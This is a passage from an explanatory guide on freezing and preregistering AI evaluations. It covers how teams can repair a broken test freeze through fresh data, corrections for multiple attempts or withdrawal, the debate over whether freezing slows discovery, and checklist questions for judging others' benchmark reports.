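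Epoch AI had taken a similar shortcut with a smaller correction. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a problem whose statement was faulty. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on only the models that had scored over 10% on the tier, adjusted their scores and raised the version number. Weaker models would probably have failed the corrected problem anyway, and one problem in about 50 is worth only about 2 points. The shortcut is defensible because Epoch AI chose the models by a stated rule and published that rule.

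### Repairing a breach

A team that breaks its own freeze may be able to undo the damage. If it loosened the judge's instructions after the test but kept the filter's outputs, it can run the frozen judge on those outputs and recover the planned result. It can also restore deleted prompts or the original cut-off. This doesn't work once test scores have influenced the choice of model, as when the team picked the best of twenty new versions by test score, and that version got 902 prompts right. The team then has four options.

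| Option | What the team needs | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Call the result exploratory | An account of what happened | An accurate description, but no valid score or pass |
| Test on fresh data | New prompts and a final filter | An unbiased score and a valid pass or fail |
| Correct for the number of attempts | A complete log | A valid but weaker statistical claim |
| Withdraw the claim | A public notice | Nothing for the filter, but others stop relying on the number |

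**Calling the result exploratory** takes no extra work. The team can still say the version looks promising and use it as the starting point for the next one, but it can't say that the filter passed.

**Fresh data** are the most effective repair, provided that the new prompts come from the same population and the team also freezes the new test, including the number of retests. A filter with a true accuracy of 89% has about a 17% chance of classifying at least 900 of 1,000 prompts correctly. If the team would draw a second set after a failure, the chance of reaching 900 on either set rises to about 31%. Fresh prompts don't help if the judge is faulty.

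To correct for the number of attempts, the team needs to know how many it made. For twenty versions, the Bonferroni correction raises the P-value of 902 correct answers from just under 2% to about a third, so the result is no longer evidence of improvement. The correction is valid only if the team built all twenty before seeing their test scores, and it will be too small if the log omits any versions.

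**Withdrawal** is the remaining option when the team has neither a complete log nor any prospect of fresh data, or when it can't trust the test itself. Dong withdrew a study on a second benchmark without reporting any of its numbers. In the first run, the test code shown to the models was broken on all 300 tasks, and the repair damaged 26 of them in a new way. A third run, with clean materials, reproduced five of the six surprising findings from the second, but the frozen criterion required all six to reproduce.

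### Does freezing slow discovery?

Strict rules have a real drawback, because some of the five findings in Dong's withdrawn study may well be true. Dong leaves open whether they should have counted. Vaccaro also concedes that researchers who follow a plan strictly will sometimes have to report an analysis they no longer think is best.

Vaccaro discusses a stronger objection, that committing to a plan discourages the unplanned exploration behind some of the field's most important findings. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like and report whatever surprises them, as long as they label it exploratory and confirm it separately. The filter's freeze fixes only the last step, so the team may still rewrite the model, the prompts and the training data twenty times. In Shin's study, the agent tried hundreds of versions with a fixed evaluator and log.

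Others argue that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a favourable result and leave no trace of the search. Psychology offers some evidence for this concern. In a large replication project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if registration reduces selective reporting. But more careful researchers may also be more likely to register, so the comparison doesn't show how much registration contributes.

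The direct cost of a full audit can be small. Ning and colleagues spent about $54 and $61 on model use for two of theirs. A company that tests a new version every day would probably still find that too much to spend on minor changes, and could save full audits for results that it publishes or uses to approve a release.

### Questions for judging someone else's report

Published results often leave out the information needed to judge them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. A reader may therefore have to put these questions to the authors:

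- Who saw test results, and what could they still change afterwards?
- Can an outsider confirm the date of the plan, and does it cover the evaluator, the cut-off, the pass bar and the split?
- How many versions, prompts, seeds and judges did the authors try, and did they log them all?
- Who held the test data, and who ran the scoring code?
- What changed after the first result, and what did the authors know when they changed it?
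- Did they rescore the baselines after the change, and what was the result under the original rules?
- Is the claimed improvement larger than luck would produce with this many attempts on a test set of this size?
- Has anyone else tested the final model on new data?
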